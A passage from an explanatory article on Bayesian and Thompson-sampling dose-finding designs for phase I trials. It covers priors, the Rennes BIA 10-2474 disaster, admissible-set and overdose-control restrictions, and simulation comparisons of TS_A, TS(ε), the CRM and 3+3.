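Algorithms designed only to identify the right dose do not solve the problem. Aziz and colleagues adapt one such algorithm, Sequential Halving, which tests all the remaining doses equally and then drops the half whose observed toxicity is farthest from the target. With 36 patients and six doses, it gives each of the six doses to two patients, then each of the best three to four patients, then each of the best two to six patients. The bound on its error probability shrinks exponentially with the number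 of patients, much faster than log(n)/n, but for the doses in the table it would take about 90,000 patients to guarantee a correct choice 90% of the time. In the 36-patient trial, at least two patients would always get the highest dose, however toxic it was. Aziz and colleagues call this "highly unethical" unless investigators already know they have excluded doses that are too toxic.

### Why exploration costs more in medicine than in advertising

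Regret adds up the losses from each choice, which makes sense when later gains can make up for earlier losses. A website that shows a visitor a poor advertisement loses a fraction of a cent and can show a better one to the next visitor. But good outcomes in later patients cannot make up for a death, and a death can stop the trial before those patients are treated. The algorithm also records a toxicity as 1 whether the patient recovers in a week or dies.

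Learning which option is best takes a roughly fixed amount of exploration, however many people take part. A website can spread that exploration over millions of visitors, but a phase I trial has to spread it over a few dozen patients. Many more patients may benefit after the trial, but they benefit from the dose it recommends. Giving most trial participants the MTD doesn't help these later patients unless it also improves the recommendation.

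In advertising, moreover, the company that pays for exploration also collects the profit, whereas in a trial one patient takes the risky dose and other patients benefit from the result. Cancer patients may at least hope that the drug will help them, but healthy volunteers can expect no medical benefit, and people disagree about whether consent makes this fair. Thompson's hope of sparing patients an inferior treatment is a good argument for adapting to the data, but a weaker one for unrestricted Thompson sampling. In any dose-finding trial, somebody has to be the first to take each new dose, and what matters to that person is how much higher it is than the doses already tested.

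Toxicity may appear late, but the simple algorithm assumes that each patient's outcome is known before the next patient arrives. Suppose a dose harms everyone who takes it, but only on the fifth day, and one new patient starts it each day. On the morning of the fifth day, four patients have taken the dose and none has had a toxicity. If the algorithm counts all four as safe outcomes, the posterior for the dose's toxicity rate is Beta(1,5). Its mean is 0.17, which is below the target even though the true rate is 100%.

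The dose–toxicity curve may also be so steep that patients can do well at every dose below the toxic threshold, which encourages investigators to keep raising the dose. With a more gradual curve, a few side effects at one dose would warn them to expect more at the next.

### The Rennes trial

Both dangers probably contributed to a disaster in Rennes, France, in January 2016, during a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in healthy volunteers. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial hoped to use the drug for nerve pain and hired a specialist centre, Biotrial, to test it. The trial raised the dose from one group to the next according to a preset plan, not by Thompson sampling.

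The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which the French medicines agency ANSM commissioned from outside experts, describes how volunteers in the first part of the trial took single doses, rising from 0.25 mg to 100 mg, without serious toxicity. In the second part, groups of six took the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 mg, also without serious toxicity. Two people on 10 mg had brief episodes of blurred vision, but the investigators did not consider them relevant, and nobody on 20 mg had the same symptom.

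The next six volunteers took 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them went to hospital in a serious condition. The other five took their sixth dose the next morning, before doctors had the results of the hospitalised volunteer's brain scan. Five of the six developed neurological symptoms. One died, and two others still had symptoms when they left hospital.

Before this, the 24 volunteers who took lower daily doses had come through safely, as had those who took a single dose twice as large. The committee wrote that it was "as if something gave way" at a certain dose or concentration. The drug's inhibition of its target enzyme rose from none to almost complete within an unusually narrow range of concentrations, and in humans 5 mg was already enough to reach that level. The committee thought that at the much higher dose, the drug had probably built up in the brain over several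 days and bound to something other than its target. That would explain why 50 mg a day was more dangerous than 100 mg taken once.

Some researchers accepted only part of this explanation. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* agrees that harm to five out of six people points to the dose rather than to one person's unusual biology, but considers accumulation an unlikely cause. *Beyond Body Weight*, a more recent review, attributes the harm to the drug's effects on related enzymes, which occurred in humans at doses animals had seemed to tolerate.

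A better prior might not have helped much either. The committee found nothing in the animal studies that should have prevented human trials, although it judged the drug less safe in animals than similar compounds. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that animals showed weakness and poor coordination even at doses below the toxic ones. The animal data also suggested that blocking the enzyme completely in humans would take 10 to 40 mg, several times the dose that was needed.

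*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* finds that drugs other than cancer drugs seldom cause serious side effects in trials with healthy volunteers. But the Rennes trial showed that a drug can look safe at every dose tested and still be deadly at the next, so an algorithm that learns only from observed toxicities could also have escalated to 50 mg.

Unrestricted Thompson sampling could have reached a harmful dose much sooner. The daily-dosing part of the trial had six planned dose levels, up to 100 mg a day. With independent uniform priors, the second group would have been as likely to get 100 mg a day as 5 mg. The committee considered even the actual step, from 20 to 50 mg, too abrupt, because earlier daily doses had only doubled each time and the most recent measurements of how the body handled repeated doses came from the 10 mg group. The committee recommended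 smaller steps near the top of the range, and starting volunteers in the same group at different times so that if one reacted badly, the others could be protected.

After the death, the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on first-in-human trials. The new version took effect in February 2018, and according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, it also covers early trials with adaptive protocols.

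## Choosing the prior and the dose–response model

Until the first outcome comes in, the prior alone determines how likely Thompson sampling is to choose each dose. Independent uniform priors leave out what doctors already know from animal studies, earlier trials and related drugs. Designers can use this knowledge by choosing a dose–response curve and a prior for its parameters. Their choice changes which doses patients get, sometimes in ways they did not intend.

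### Drawing a whole curve

Aziz and colleagues use a two-parameter logistic model, a common choice for the continual reassessment method (CRM):

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁uₖ))

Raising β₀ raises the toxicity probability pₖ of every dose, and β₁, which is always positive, sets how steeply toxicity rises with dose. The model uses a scaled dose uₖ in place of the dose in milligrams. Clinicians first guess the toxicity probability gₖ of each dose. The designers then choose uₖ so that the curve passes through these guesses when β₀ and β₁ equal their prior means. If those means are 0 and 1, uₖ = log(gₖ/(1 − gₖ)).

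The prior describes how far the true curve might be from the guesses. Aziz and colleagues give β₀ a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, and β₁ an exponential distribution with mean 1. After each group of patients, the computer updates both distributions by simulation, because the posterior has no simple formula. It then draws one pair of values, which determines the toxicity of every dose. The table shows the guesses from the paper's simulations and the curve for one possible draw, β₀ = −0.5 and β₁ = 1.2.

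| Dose | Clinicians' guess | Scaled dose uₖ | Toxicity on the drawn curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −2.75 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −1.99 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |

If the target toxicity is 0.30, the next patient gets dose 5. Toxicity rises with dose on every curve that can be sampled, so no sampled curve can show dose 5 as safer than dose 2.

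As in the CRM, one patient's outcome changes the estimates for every dose. Suppose the only possible curves were the clinicians' guesses and the drawn curve in the table, and both were equally likely. A patient takes dose 3 and has a toxicity. The probability of a toxicity at that dose is 0.20 under the guesses and 0.10 under the drawn curve, so the probability that the guesses are right rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The estimated toxicity of dose 6, which nobody has taken, rises from 0.44 to 0.46. The chance that the next patient gets dose 5 falls from 0.50 to 0.34, because dose 5 is the right dose only on the milder, drawn curve.

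### Efficacy that levels off

For drugs whose benefit levels off, Aziz and colleagues add a second logistic curve, for efficacy:

qₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ₀ − γ₁vₘ)), where m is the smaller of k and τ

The scaled doses v come from clinicians' guesses about efficacy, in the same way as u. The new parameter τ is the dose at which efficacy stops rising. Clinicians can say which values of τ they find most plausible, or the designers can give every dose the same prior probability.

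Each draw now consists of a toxicity curve, an efficacy curve and a value of τ, and the patient gets the dose that would be the minimal effective dose (MED) if all three were true. Suppose the efficacy guesses for six doses are 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.59. If the drawn values of γ₀ and γ₁ equal their prior means and τ = 3, efficacy stays at 0.30 from dose 3 upwards, and the patient gets dose 3 if its drawn toxicity is acceptable. If τ = 5 instead, efficacy keeps rising until it reaches 0.50 at dose 5, and the patient gets dose 5 if its drawn toxicity is acceptable.

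The trial can locate the plateau only if some patients take doses above it, where they face more toxicity for no extra benefit. In simulated trials of 60 patients, this sampler recommended the best dose more often than an existing design in four of six scenarios with a plateau, but it gave fewer patients the best dose during the trial.

### Why a vague prior can favour the highest dose

If a drawn toxicity curve lies wholly below the target, the highest dose is the closest to the target and counts as the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). This holds even for a curve that rises only from 0.20 at the lowest dose to 0.21 at the highest, or one that is almost zero throughout. If the curve lies wholly above the target, the lowest dose counts as the MTD. A middle dose counts as the MTD only if the curve crosses the target near it.

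Under the prior and guesses above, 47% of curves lie wholly below a target of 0.30 and 43% lie wholly above it, so a prior with a variance of 100 is more informative than it looks. The next table gives each dose's probability of being the MTD before any patient has taken the drug.

| Dose | Standard deviation of β₀ = 10 (variance 100) | Standard deviation of β₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 29% |
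| 2 | 2% | 8% |
| 3 | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% |
| 6 | 47% | 26% |

The clinicians guessed that dose 4 was exactly on target, but the wide prior gives it a 2% chance. Even with a standard deviation of 1, the two extreme doses together have more than half the probability.

A few good results then make the problem worse. If three patients take the lowest dose without toxicity, most of the high curves become implausible, while the low curves remain plausible. Under the wide prior, unrestricted Thompson sampling would give the fourth patient the highest dose with a probability of about 0.85. With independent uniform priors, the probability was 0.15.

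Aziz and colleagues avoided this by starting every simulated trial at the lowest dose and raising the dose until the first toxicity. The effect is still visible in their results. In one scenario, the six doses had toxicity probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75, so dose 2 was the MTD. The table shows the share of 36 patients who got each of the two highest doses.

| Method | Dose 5 | Dose 6 |
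|---|---|---|
| Independent Thompson sampling | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Thompson sampling with the logistic curve | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| CRM with the same curve | 2.4% | 1.7% |

The curve reduced exploration by about three quarters at dose 5 but by only a fifth at dose 6, which harms three patients in four. The sampler with the curve gave more patients dose 6 than dose 5 in all nine scenarios, including six in which both doses were above the MTD. In two of those six, it gave the highest dose to more patients than the independent version.

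The problem also arises outside Thompson sampling. Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando (2025), in *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, warn that flat or very wide priors on a curve's parameters produce U-shaped priors for the probability of toxicity, with spikes at 0 and 1. That may suit the lowest and highest doses, but doctors usually expect moderate toxicity in between. Wakayama and colleagues therefore specify plausible ranges for the toxicity of each dose, then search for the parameter priors that come closest to reproducing those ranges.

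Designers can also choose a prior based on the chance it gives each dose of being the best. *TRAFIC*, the statistical plan for a continual reassessment method (CRM) trial in rheumatoid arthritis, notes that a prior with a large variance can still be informative about the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Its designers instead chose the variance that gave each of five doses a nearly equal prior chance of being the MTD.

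Equal chances are harder to achieve when a trial has two criteria. Alger, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes*, study trials that find one MTD from doctors' reports of side effects and another from patients' reports, then use the lower of the two. If there are M doses and each criterion favours none of them, the prior probability that dose d is the final choice is

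(2(M − d) + 1) / M²

With five doses, this gives 36% to the lowest and 4% to the highest. Designers who set each prior to be neutral would therefore unintentionally get a cautious one. Alger and colleagues correct this by choosing the two priors together.

### Models without a fixed curve

A logistic curve can also have the wrong shape. The efficacy of some vaccines, for example, peaks at a middle dose and then falls. Benest, Rhodes and colleagues (2022), in *The Correlated Beta Dose Optimisation Approach*, assume only that similar doses have similar effects. They start with a Beta distribution for each dose and let every outcome count as a fraction of an outcome at nearby doses. With doses scaled from 0 to 1, the fraction is

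K(dᵢ, dⱼ) = exp(−(dᵢ − dⱼ)²/l²)

With l set to 0.2, if a participant has a toxicity at dose 0.6, that dose's distribution changes from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1). The distributions for doses 0.4 and 0.8 change to Beta(1.37,1), and those for doses 0.2 and 1.0 hardly change. Gaussian-process models for insulin similarly use an outcome at one dose to update the estimates for nearby doses.

This approach uses Thompson sampling. For each participant, it draws an efficacy value and, where it matters, a toxicity value for every dose, then assigns the dose with the best combination. In seven simulated single-dose vaccines, it usually found a dose at least as effective as those found by other methods, and it stopped improving after about 30 to 90 participants. In small trials, a fitted curve did better when efficacy rose with dose and then levelled off.

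The method used by Benest and colleagues does not assume that toxicity rises with the dose, so a toxicity at a dose of 0.6 barely lowers the estimated safety of the highest dose. This would be dangerous with a cancer drug. They also placed no limits on escalation, so the first participant could get any dose.

The model in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, September 2026) assumes that toxicity rises with dose but does not fix the shape of the curve. It measures toxicity as a continuous score and defines the MTD as the highest dose at which the chance of a dangerously high score stays within a limit. The model adds up 200 regression trees, each of which divides the dose range into intervals and gives each interval a constant level. In one version, each tree's level can only rise with dose. The other version fits the trees without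 this constraint, then adjusts their sum so that it never falls as the dose increases.

Lee uses escalation with overdose control (EWOC) instead of Thompson sampling, giving patients a dose near the 5th percentile of the posterior distribution for the MTD. The choice of rule matters because the edge effect appears here too. When a drawn curve never reaches the toxicity limit, the MTD for that draw is the top of the dose range. Thompson sampling would give the highest dose as often as such draws occurred, whereas EWOC would give it only once they made up about 95% of the posterior.

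Lee simulated 100 trials of 45 patients for each of seven curves. When mean toxicity rose exponentially with the dose, a straight-line model led to 5.7 serious toxicities per trial, compared with 0.7 for the version with the adjusted total. When toxicity rose steeply at first and then more slowly, the straight-line model led to none, but its final dose was 20% away from the true MTD, compared with about 9% for the trees. When the true curve was a straight line, the straight-line model was the most accurate, with an error of 1.2% against 3% to 4% for the trees. The flexible model therefore loses some accuracy when the simple one is right, but much less than a simple model can lose when it is wrong.

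The trees also have priors, and a limit on dose increases can hide their influence. Lee changed one prior setting and refitted the model to the same data from 20 simulated trials of 36 patients each. On the straight-line curve, the dose that EWOC proposed rose by 3.5 units on average, but the dose that patients would get rose by only 0.4 because the trial capped each increase. The true MTD was 50 units, and the error in the model's central estimate of it grew by 12.7.

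### Weighing a prior in patients

Clinicians seldom have an opinion about the variance of β₀, but they can say how many patients' results it would take to change their minds. Benest and colleagues turn an expert's best guess p, and a confidence of c patients, into the prior

Beta(pc + 1, (1 − p)c + 1)

Suppose a related drug caused toxicities in 6 of 20 patients at a comparable dose, and the designers give each of those patients a quarter of the weight of a new patient. The prior guess is then p = 0.3, with a weight of c = 5 patients, which gives a Beta(2.5, 4.5) prior whose most likely value is p. If five patients take the new drug without toxicity, the posterior is Beta(2.5, 9.5), and the most likely value drops to 0.15, halfway between the prior guess and the observed rate of 0. If the earlier patients had full weight (c = 20), it would drop only to 0.24.

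The number of patients a prior is worth depends on the counting convention, so the convention should be stated. *A product of independent beta probabilities dose escalation design*, which describes a method for testing pairs of drugs, uses the sum of the two Beta parameters. This makes the uniform prior worth two patients, whereas Benest and colleagues would count it as none.

Designers can estimate the weight of a curve's prior in a similar way. If the prior for a dose's toxicity has mean m and standard deviation s, the Beta distribution with the same mean and spread has parameters that add up to

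m(1 − m)/s² − 1

A prior with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.15 carries as much information as about eight patients. The wide logistic prior above carries only as much as 0.2 of a patient at dose 6, so a single patient who took that dose without toxicity would lower its estimated probability of toxicity from 0.50 to 0.08. A prior this weak can be dangerous because very little data can make a dose look safe.

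The right weight for earlier data depends on how closely the earlier patients and drug resemble the new ones. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* proposes estimating how similar the dose–toxicity curves of two patient populations are before combining their data. In *A phase I dose-finding design with incorporation of historical information*, the prior represents how confident the designers are that each dose is the MTD, such as 70% for the third of five doses and 45% for its neighbours. The simulations test the same prior in 20 scenarios with the MTD at various doses. Any design with an informative prior should be tested this way, because the results show how much worse it performs when the experts are wrong.

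### When the prior is wrong

Benest and colleagues compared correct expert priors with badly wrong ones, in which a dose that worked for 20% of people had a prior estimate of 80%. They gave each prior a weight of 3 or 20 participants per dose. In all seven scenarios, the correct priors led to better final doses and more benefit for participants than uniform priors did, and the wrong priors led to worse results. With the wrong prior at a weight of 20, trials of up to 300 participants failed to find a nearly optimal dose in six of the seven scenarios. This is probably because the sampler seldom tried the doses that the prior underestimated, so it didn't collect enough data to correct the prior.

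Some theorems also address wrong priors, but they concern maximising a reward, not finding an MTD. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study a special case in which the prior gives the true model probability p. They prove that regret over T decisions is at most of order √(T/p) when the prior is poor and √((1 − p)T) when it is good. Lowering p from 0.25 to 0.01 makes the poor-prior bound five times as large. If p = 0, no amount of data would lead the algorithm to the true model.

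*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) compares Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one, meaning the distribution that the true success rates come from. Over H decisions, the expected difference in total reward is at most

2H² × TV × B

Here B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two options, and TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With 36 patients and B = 1, the trial can lose at most 36. The bound is below that only if TV is less than 0.014, and no clinician could specify a prior that precisely.

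*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) argues that such worst-case results can mislead, and derives a different bound on the average loss per decision. For A options and T decisions, it is

√(A log(A) / (2T)) + √(A × KL / 2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the assumed prior is from the right one. The penalty for a wrong prior no longer grows with the number of decisions, but it doesn't shrink either. With six options and a divergence of only 0.01, it is 0.17 per patient. For 36 patients the other term is 0.39, so this bound says little about a small trial either. For now, designers have to rely on simulations to find out how much a wrong prior would harm their patients.

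### One cautious prior and two drugs

Whether a cautious prior protects patients depends on the drug. Suppose a trial has two doses and a target toxicity of 0.30, the higher dose is more effective, and only two dose–response curves are possible.

| Curve | Toxicity of the lower dose | Toxicity of the higher dose | Right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.10 | 0.30 | Higher |
| Steep | 0.25 | 0.70 | Lower |

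A neutral prior gives the gentle and steep curves a probability of 0.50 each, while a cautious prior gives the gentle curve only 0.10. The first three patients take the lower dose and none has a toxicity. This outcome has a probability of 0.73 on the gentle curve and 0.42 on the steep one, so the probability of the gentle curve rises to 0.63 under the neutral prior and 0.16 under the cautious one. Thompson sampling gives the fourth patient the higher dose with these same probabilities.

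If the drug's true curve is steep, the cautious prior prevents an overdose in about 47 of every 100 such trials. It lowers the fourth patient's risk of toxicity from 54% under the neutral prior to 32%.

If the true curve is gentle, the same prior gives the fourth patient the lower dose 84% of the time, even though the higher dose is the right one. It also makes the trial slow to return to the higher dose after a chance toxicity. Three in ten patients on the higher dose will have a toxicity. If the first patient given that dose has one, the chance that the next patient gets it falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Five more patients would then have to take the lower dose without toxicity to bring that chance back to 0.16.

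Alger and colleagues show the same thing happening in a simulated trial of 39 patients, in which dose 5, the highest, was the maximum tolerated dose. With a prior that gave every dose an equal chance, everyone from the fifth group of three onwards got dose 5. With the unintentionally cautious prior, only the fifth and sixth groups did. The method then classified dose 5 as too toxic, gave the remaining 21 patients dose 4, and recommended dose 4 at the end.

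Across 36 scenarios, the cautious prior gave 47% of patients too low a dose and 30% too high a dose, compared with 42% and 36% under the neutral prior. When the highest dose was the maximum tolerated dose, the neutral prior identified it in 38% of trials and the cautious prior in 25%. In the 12 scenarios for which Alger and colleagues counted toxicities, the neutral prior caused at most about half a toxicity more per trial than the cautious one, whether doctors or patients reported them.

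Their design is a form of the continual reassessment method, which always gives the dose that currently looks best, so it could stop using dose 5 permanently after two groups of patients. Thompson sampling would have kept trying dose 5 occasionally, so the cautious prior would more likely have delayed the discovery than prevented it.

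## Restricting which doses can be drawn

Designers can keep the random draws of Thompson sampling and still rule out the most dangerous doses. Most methods do this with an admissible set, the doses that the trial's safety rules allow for the next patient. The computer updates this set after every group of patients. Other methods reject individual draws, or replace the draw with a cap on the chance of an overdose.

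### Climbing one step at a time

The simplest rule forbids skipping an untested dose, so the next patient may get any tested dose or the lowest untested one. In the earlier example, where unrestricted Thompson sampling gave the fourth patient the highest of six doses about one time in seven, this rule would allow only dose 1 or dose 2.

A single step can still be a large increase in milligrams. *Backfilling Cohorts in Phase I Dose-Escalation Studies* (2022) therefore also caps each new dose at twice the highest dose tested so far. In the Rennes trial, where the daily dose went from 20 to 50 mg, this cap would have limited the next group to 40 mg, though nobody knows whether 40 mg would have been safe.

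Neither rule reacts to toxicity. A dose stays on the list once a patient has taken it, no matter how many people it harms, so a trial also needs a way to remove doses.

### Dropping toxic doses and stopping the trial

A common rule drops dose k, and every dose above it, if its toxicity probability pₖ very probably exceeds the target φ:

P(pₖ > φ | data) > 0.95

*Backfilling Cohorts* computes this probability from the results at dose k alone, with a uniform prior. With φ = 0.30, the rule drops a dose after toxicities in 3 of 3 patients, 4 of 6 or 5 of 9. Toxicities in 2 of 3 patients are not enough, because the probability is then only 0.92. If the rule drops the lowest dose, the trial stops without recommending any dose.

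The rule works well against extremely toxic doses but is slow to drop other doses that are too toxic. If a dose causes toxicity in 90% of patients, the first three patients on it will all have a toxicity 73% of the time. If it causes toxicity in half of patients, this happens 12.5% of the time, and the rule drops the dose within six patients in 36% of trials. The rule also has an 8% chance of wrongly dropping a dose exactly on target within six patients, and in *Backfilling Cohorts* the trial can never return to that dose.

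### TS_A: sampling from the admissible set

Aziz and colleagues combine an admissible set with Thompson sampling in a method they call TS_A. A dose is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- patients have already taken it, or it is the lowest dose they have not taken
- the posterior probability that it is more toxic than the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is at most c₁, which they set to 0.8

The computer uses the logistic model to calculate each dose's probability of being the MTD. It sets this probability to zero for inadmissible doses, rescales the others to add up to 1, and draws the next dose using the rescaled probabilities.

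Suppose patients have taken doses 1 to 3, and the posterior is as follows.

| Dose | Probability of being the MTD | Probability of being above the MTD | Chance under TS_A, c₁ = 0.8 | Chance under TS_A, c₁ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

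Unrestricted Thompson sampling would use the first column of probabilities, which would give the patient a 15% chance of getting dose 5 or 6. TS_A with c₁ = 0.8 excludes both doses. With c₁ = 0.6, it also excludes dose 4, and the trial cannot escalate until the results improve.

Rescaling can also slow escalation when the drug is milder than expected. Suppose the six doses had probabilities 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60 of being the MTD. The MTD is then dose 4 or higher with probability 0.80, but suppose the trial is not yet allowed to go above dose 4. TS_A divides the 0.70 belonging to doses 5 and 6 among the allowed doses in proportion to their probabilities, so the patient gets dose 1 and dose 4 with equal probability, 0.33. If TS_A instead drew from all six doses and replaced any draw above dose 4 with dose 4, the patient would get dose 4 with probability 0.80. That alternative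 would escalate faster, but it would be riskier whenever the model underestimated the drug's toxicity.

This version of TS_A also never stops a trial. The lowest dose cannot be more toxic than the MTD, because the MTD is always one of the doses in the trial. Even if every dose harms most patients, the lowest dose stays admissible, so designers have to add a stopping rule based on the target toxicity itself.

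### TS(ε): redrawing when the dose is far from the estimate

TS(ε) restricts doses by rejecting some draws rather than by listing the allowed doses. It first fits the dose–toxicity curve using the posterior means of the curve's parameters and finds the dose that the continual reassessment method (CRM) would choose. It then draws doses by ordinary Thompson sampling until one has a toxicity on the fitted curve within ε of that of the CRM's dose. After 50 rejections, the patient receives the least toxic of the doses drawn. With ε = 0 the method is the CRM, and with ε = 1 it is unrestricted Thompson sampling.

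How much TS(ε) explores depends on how steep the fitted curve is. Suppose the estimated toxicities of six doses are 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, the target is 0.30 and ε is 0.05. Only dose 4 has an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35, so TS(ε) can only give the dose that the CRM would choose. If the estimates are 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35, it can give doses 3 to 6.

This may explain why Aziz and colleagues got similar results with ε at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, since neighbouring doses often differ by more than these values. The method compares point estimates and ignores their uncertainty, so it can accept the highest dose before anyone has taken it.

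The limit of 50 draws can also affect which dose a patient gets. If the only acceptable dose has a 2% chance of being selected on each draw, as dose 4 had under the wide logistic prior, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 draws selects it. The patient then gets a dose chosen for its low toxicity, regardless of which dose is recommended based on the fitted curve.

### Capping the chance of an overdose

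Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) caps the chance that a patient gets more than the MTD. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) describe a procedure in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* that gives the first patient the lowest dose. They recommend stopping the trial if that patient has a toxicity. Each later patient gets the dose at which the posterior probability of exceeding the MTD equals the feasibility bound, α. If doses come from a fixed list, this is roughly the highest dose that keeps the probability at or below α.

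In the table above, EWOC would give the next patient dose 2 with α = 0.25 and dose 3 with α = 0.5. TS_A with c₁ = 0.8 admits dose 4, which has a 70% chance of being above the MTD. The two limits are not directly comparable, because EWOC always gives the highest dose it permits, while TS_A gives dose 4 only 18% of the time. Designers could also use an EWOC-style bound as the limit for TS_A, such as c₁ = 0.25, and the sampler would then choose between doses 1 and 2.

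With bound α, EWOC chooses the dose that minimises expected loss when each unit of overdose counts (1 − α)/α times as much as a unit of underdose. An overdose counts three times as much as an equal underdose at α = 0.25, and equally at α = 0.5. Clinicians may find it easier to agree on that ratio than on α.

Many trials start with a low bound and raise it as data accumulate. In a 1999 trial of the cancer drug R115777 at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, the bound α rose from 0.3 to 0.5, and the permitted doses ran from 60 to 600 mg/m². After 33 patients the next dose was 328 mg/m², but the 95% interval for the MTD still ran from 161 to 536 mg/m². Tighiouart and Rogatko also report simulations by other researchers in which EWOC overdosed fewer patients than the CRM did, but EWOC with a fixed bound was slower to settle on the right dose.

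EWOC is also coherent, meaning that it never raises the dose immediately after a patient has a toxicity and never lowers it immediately after a patient has none. Thompson sampling is not coherent, even with TS_A, because the random draw after a toxicity may be a higher dose than the last. Designers who consider that unacceptable have to add a separate rule to prevent it.

How well the cap protects patients depends on how accurate the model is. Another trial used EWOC with a target toxicity of 0.20 to test ABR-217620, a drug that directs the immune system against tumours. Six of the 39 patients (15%) had a dose-limiting toxicity. But the rate was 36% among patients with kidney cancer (4 of 11) and 7% among the others (2 of 28). The model adjusted for patients' existing antibodies but not for the type of cancer.

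Tighiouart and Rogatko conclude that the trial overdosed the kidney cancer patients. Their evidence is fairly weak, since a dose exactly on target would harm four or more of 11 patients 16% of the time, and their interval for the effect of cancer type includes zero. Still, a 15% average could easily have hidden a real problem.

### Nine simulated phase I trials

Aziz and colleagues compared the methods in nine scenarios, each with six doses, 36 patients in cohorts of three and a target toxicity of 0.30. They ran each scenario 2,000 times, with ε = 0.05 and c₁ = 0.8. The four model-based methods used the same logistic curve and the same guesses, which were close to the truth in some scenarios and far from it in others. The table shows how often each method recommended the MTD.

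| Scenario | True toxicity of doses 1 to 6 (%) | MTD | 3+3 | CRM | Unrestricted | TS(ε) | TS_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 45, 55, 60, 75, 80 | 1 | 35.2% | 77.2% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 5, 12, 15, 30, 45, 50 | 4 | 28.6% | 53.9% | 47.2% | 51.5% | 44.3% |
| 3 | 1, 3, 7, 11, 15, 30 | 6 | 67.2% | 74.1% | 80.2% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 47, 53 | 3 | 23.0% | 42.2% | 40.1% | 44.1% | 42.3% |
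| 5 | 10, 25, 40, 50, 65, 75 | 2 | 30.8% | 49.7% | 50.7% | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| 6 | 8, 12, 18, 25, 33, 39 | 5 | 18.5% | 31.2% | 29.9% | 30.4% | 26.5% |
| 7 | 15, 30, 45, 50, 60, 70 | 2 | 32.8% | 59.4% | 55.7% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| 8 | 10, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 3 | 30.8% | 60.6% | 58.5% | 59.4% | 51.9% |
| 9 | 1, 5, 8, 15, 30, 45 | 5 | 30.0% | 54.1% | 50.8% | 55.9% | 46.7% |

In scenario 6, dose 5 is the MTD by Aziz and colleagues' own definition because its toxicity rate, 33%, is closer to the target, but they mark dose 4 as correct. The 3+3 rule did badly throughout, though it may use fewer than 36 patients. Independent Thompson sampling averaged only about 26%.

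They count TS_A as better than the CRM in five of the nine scenarios, which overstates its performance. In two of those five, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, and with 2,000 runs a difference of up to about 3 points could be chance. TS_A was clearly better in scenario 3 and clearly worse in scenarios 2, 6, 8 and 9. TS(ε) was about as accurate as the CRM overall.

The argument for TS_A is that it exposed the fewest patients to the most toxic dose in scenario 4, which harmed 53% of those who took it. Unrestricted Thompson sampling gave that dose to an average of 5.7 of the 36 patients (15.7%), compared with 2.3 (6.3%) for the CRM, 2.2 (6.1%) for TS(ε) and 0.5 (1.3%) for TS_A. Because each cohort of three patients gets the same dose, at most about one in six TS_A trials used it.

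The next table shows how many patients got a dose above the MTD. It leaves out scenario 3, where the MTD was the highest dose.

| Scenario | CRM | Unrestricted | TS(ε) | TS_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
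| 9 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

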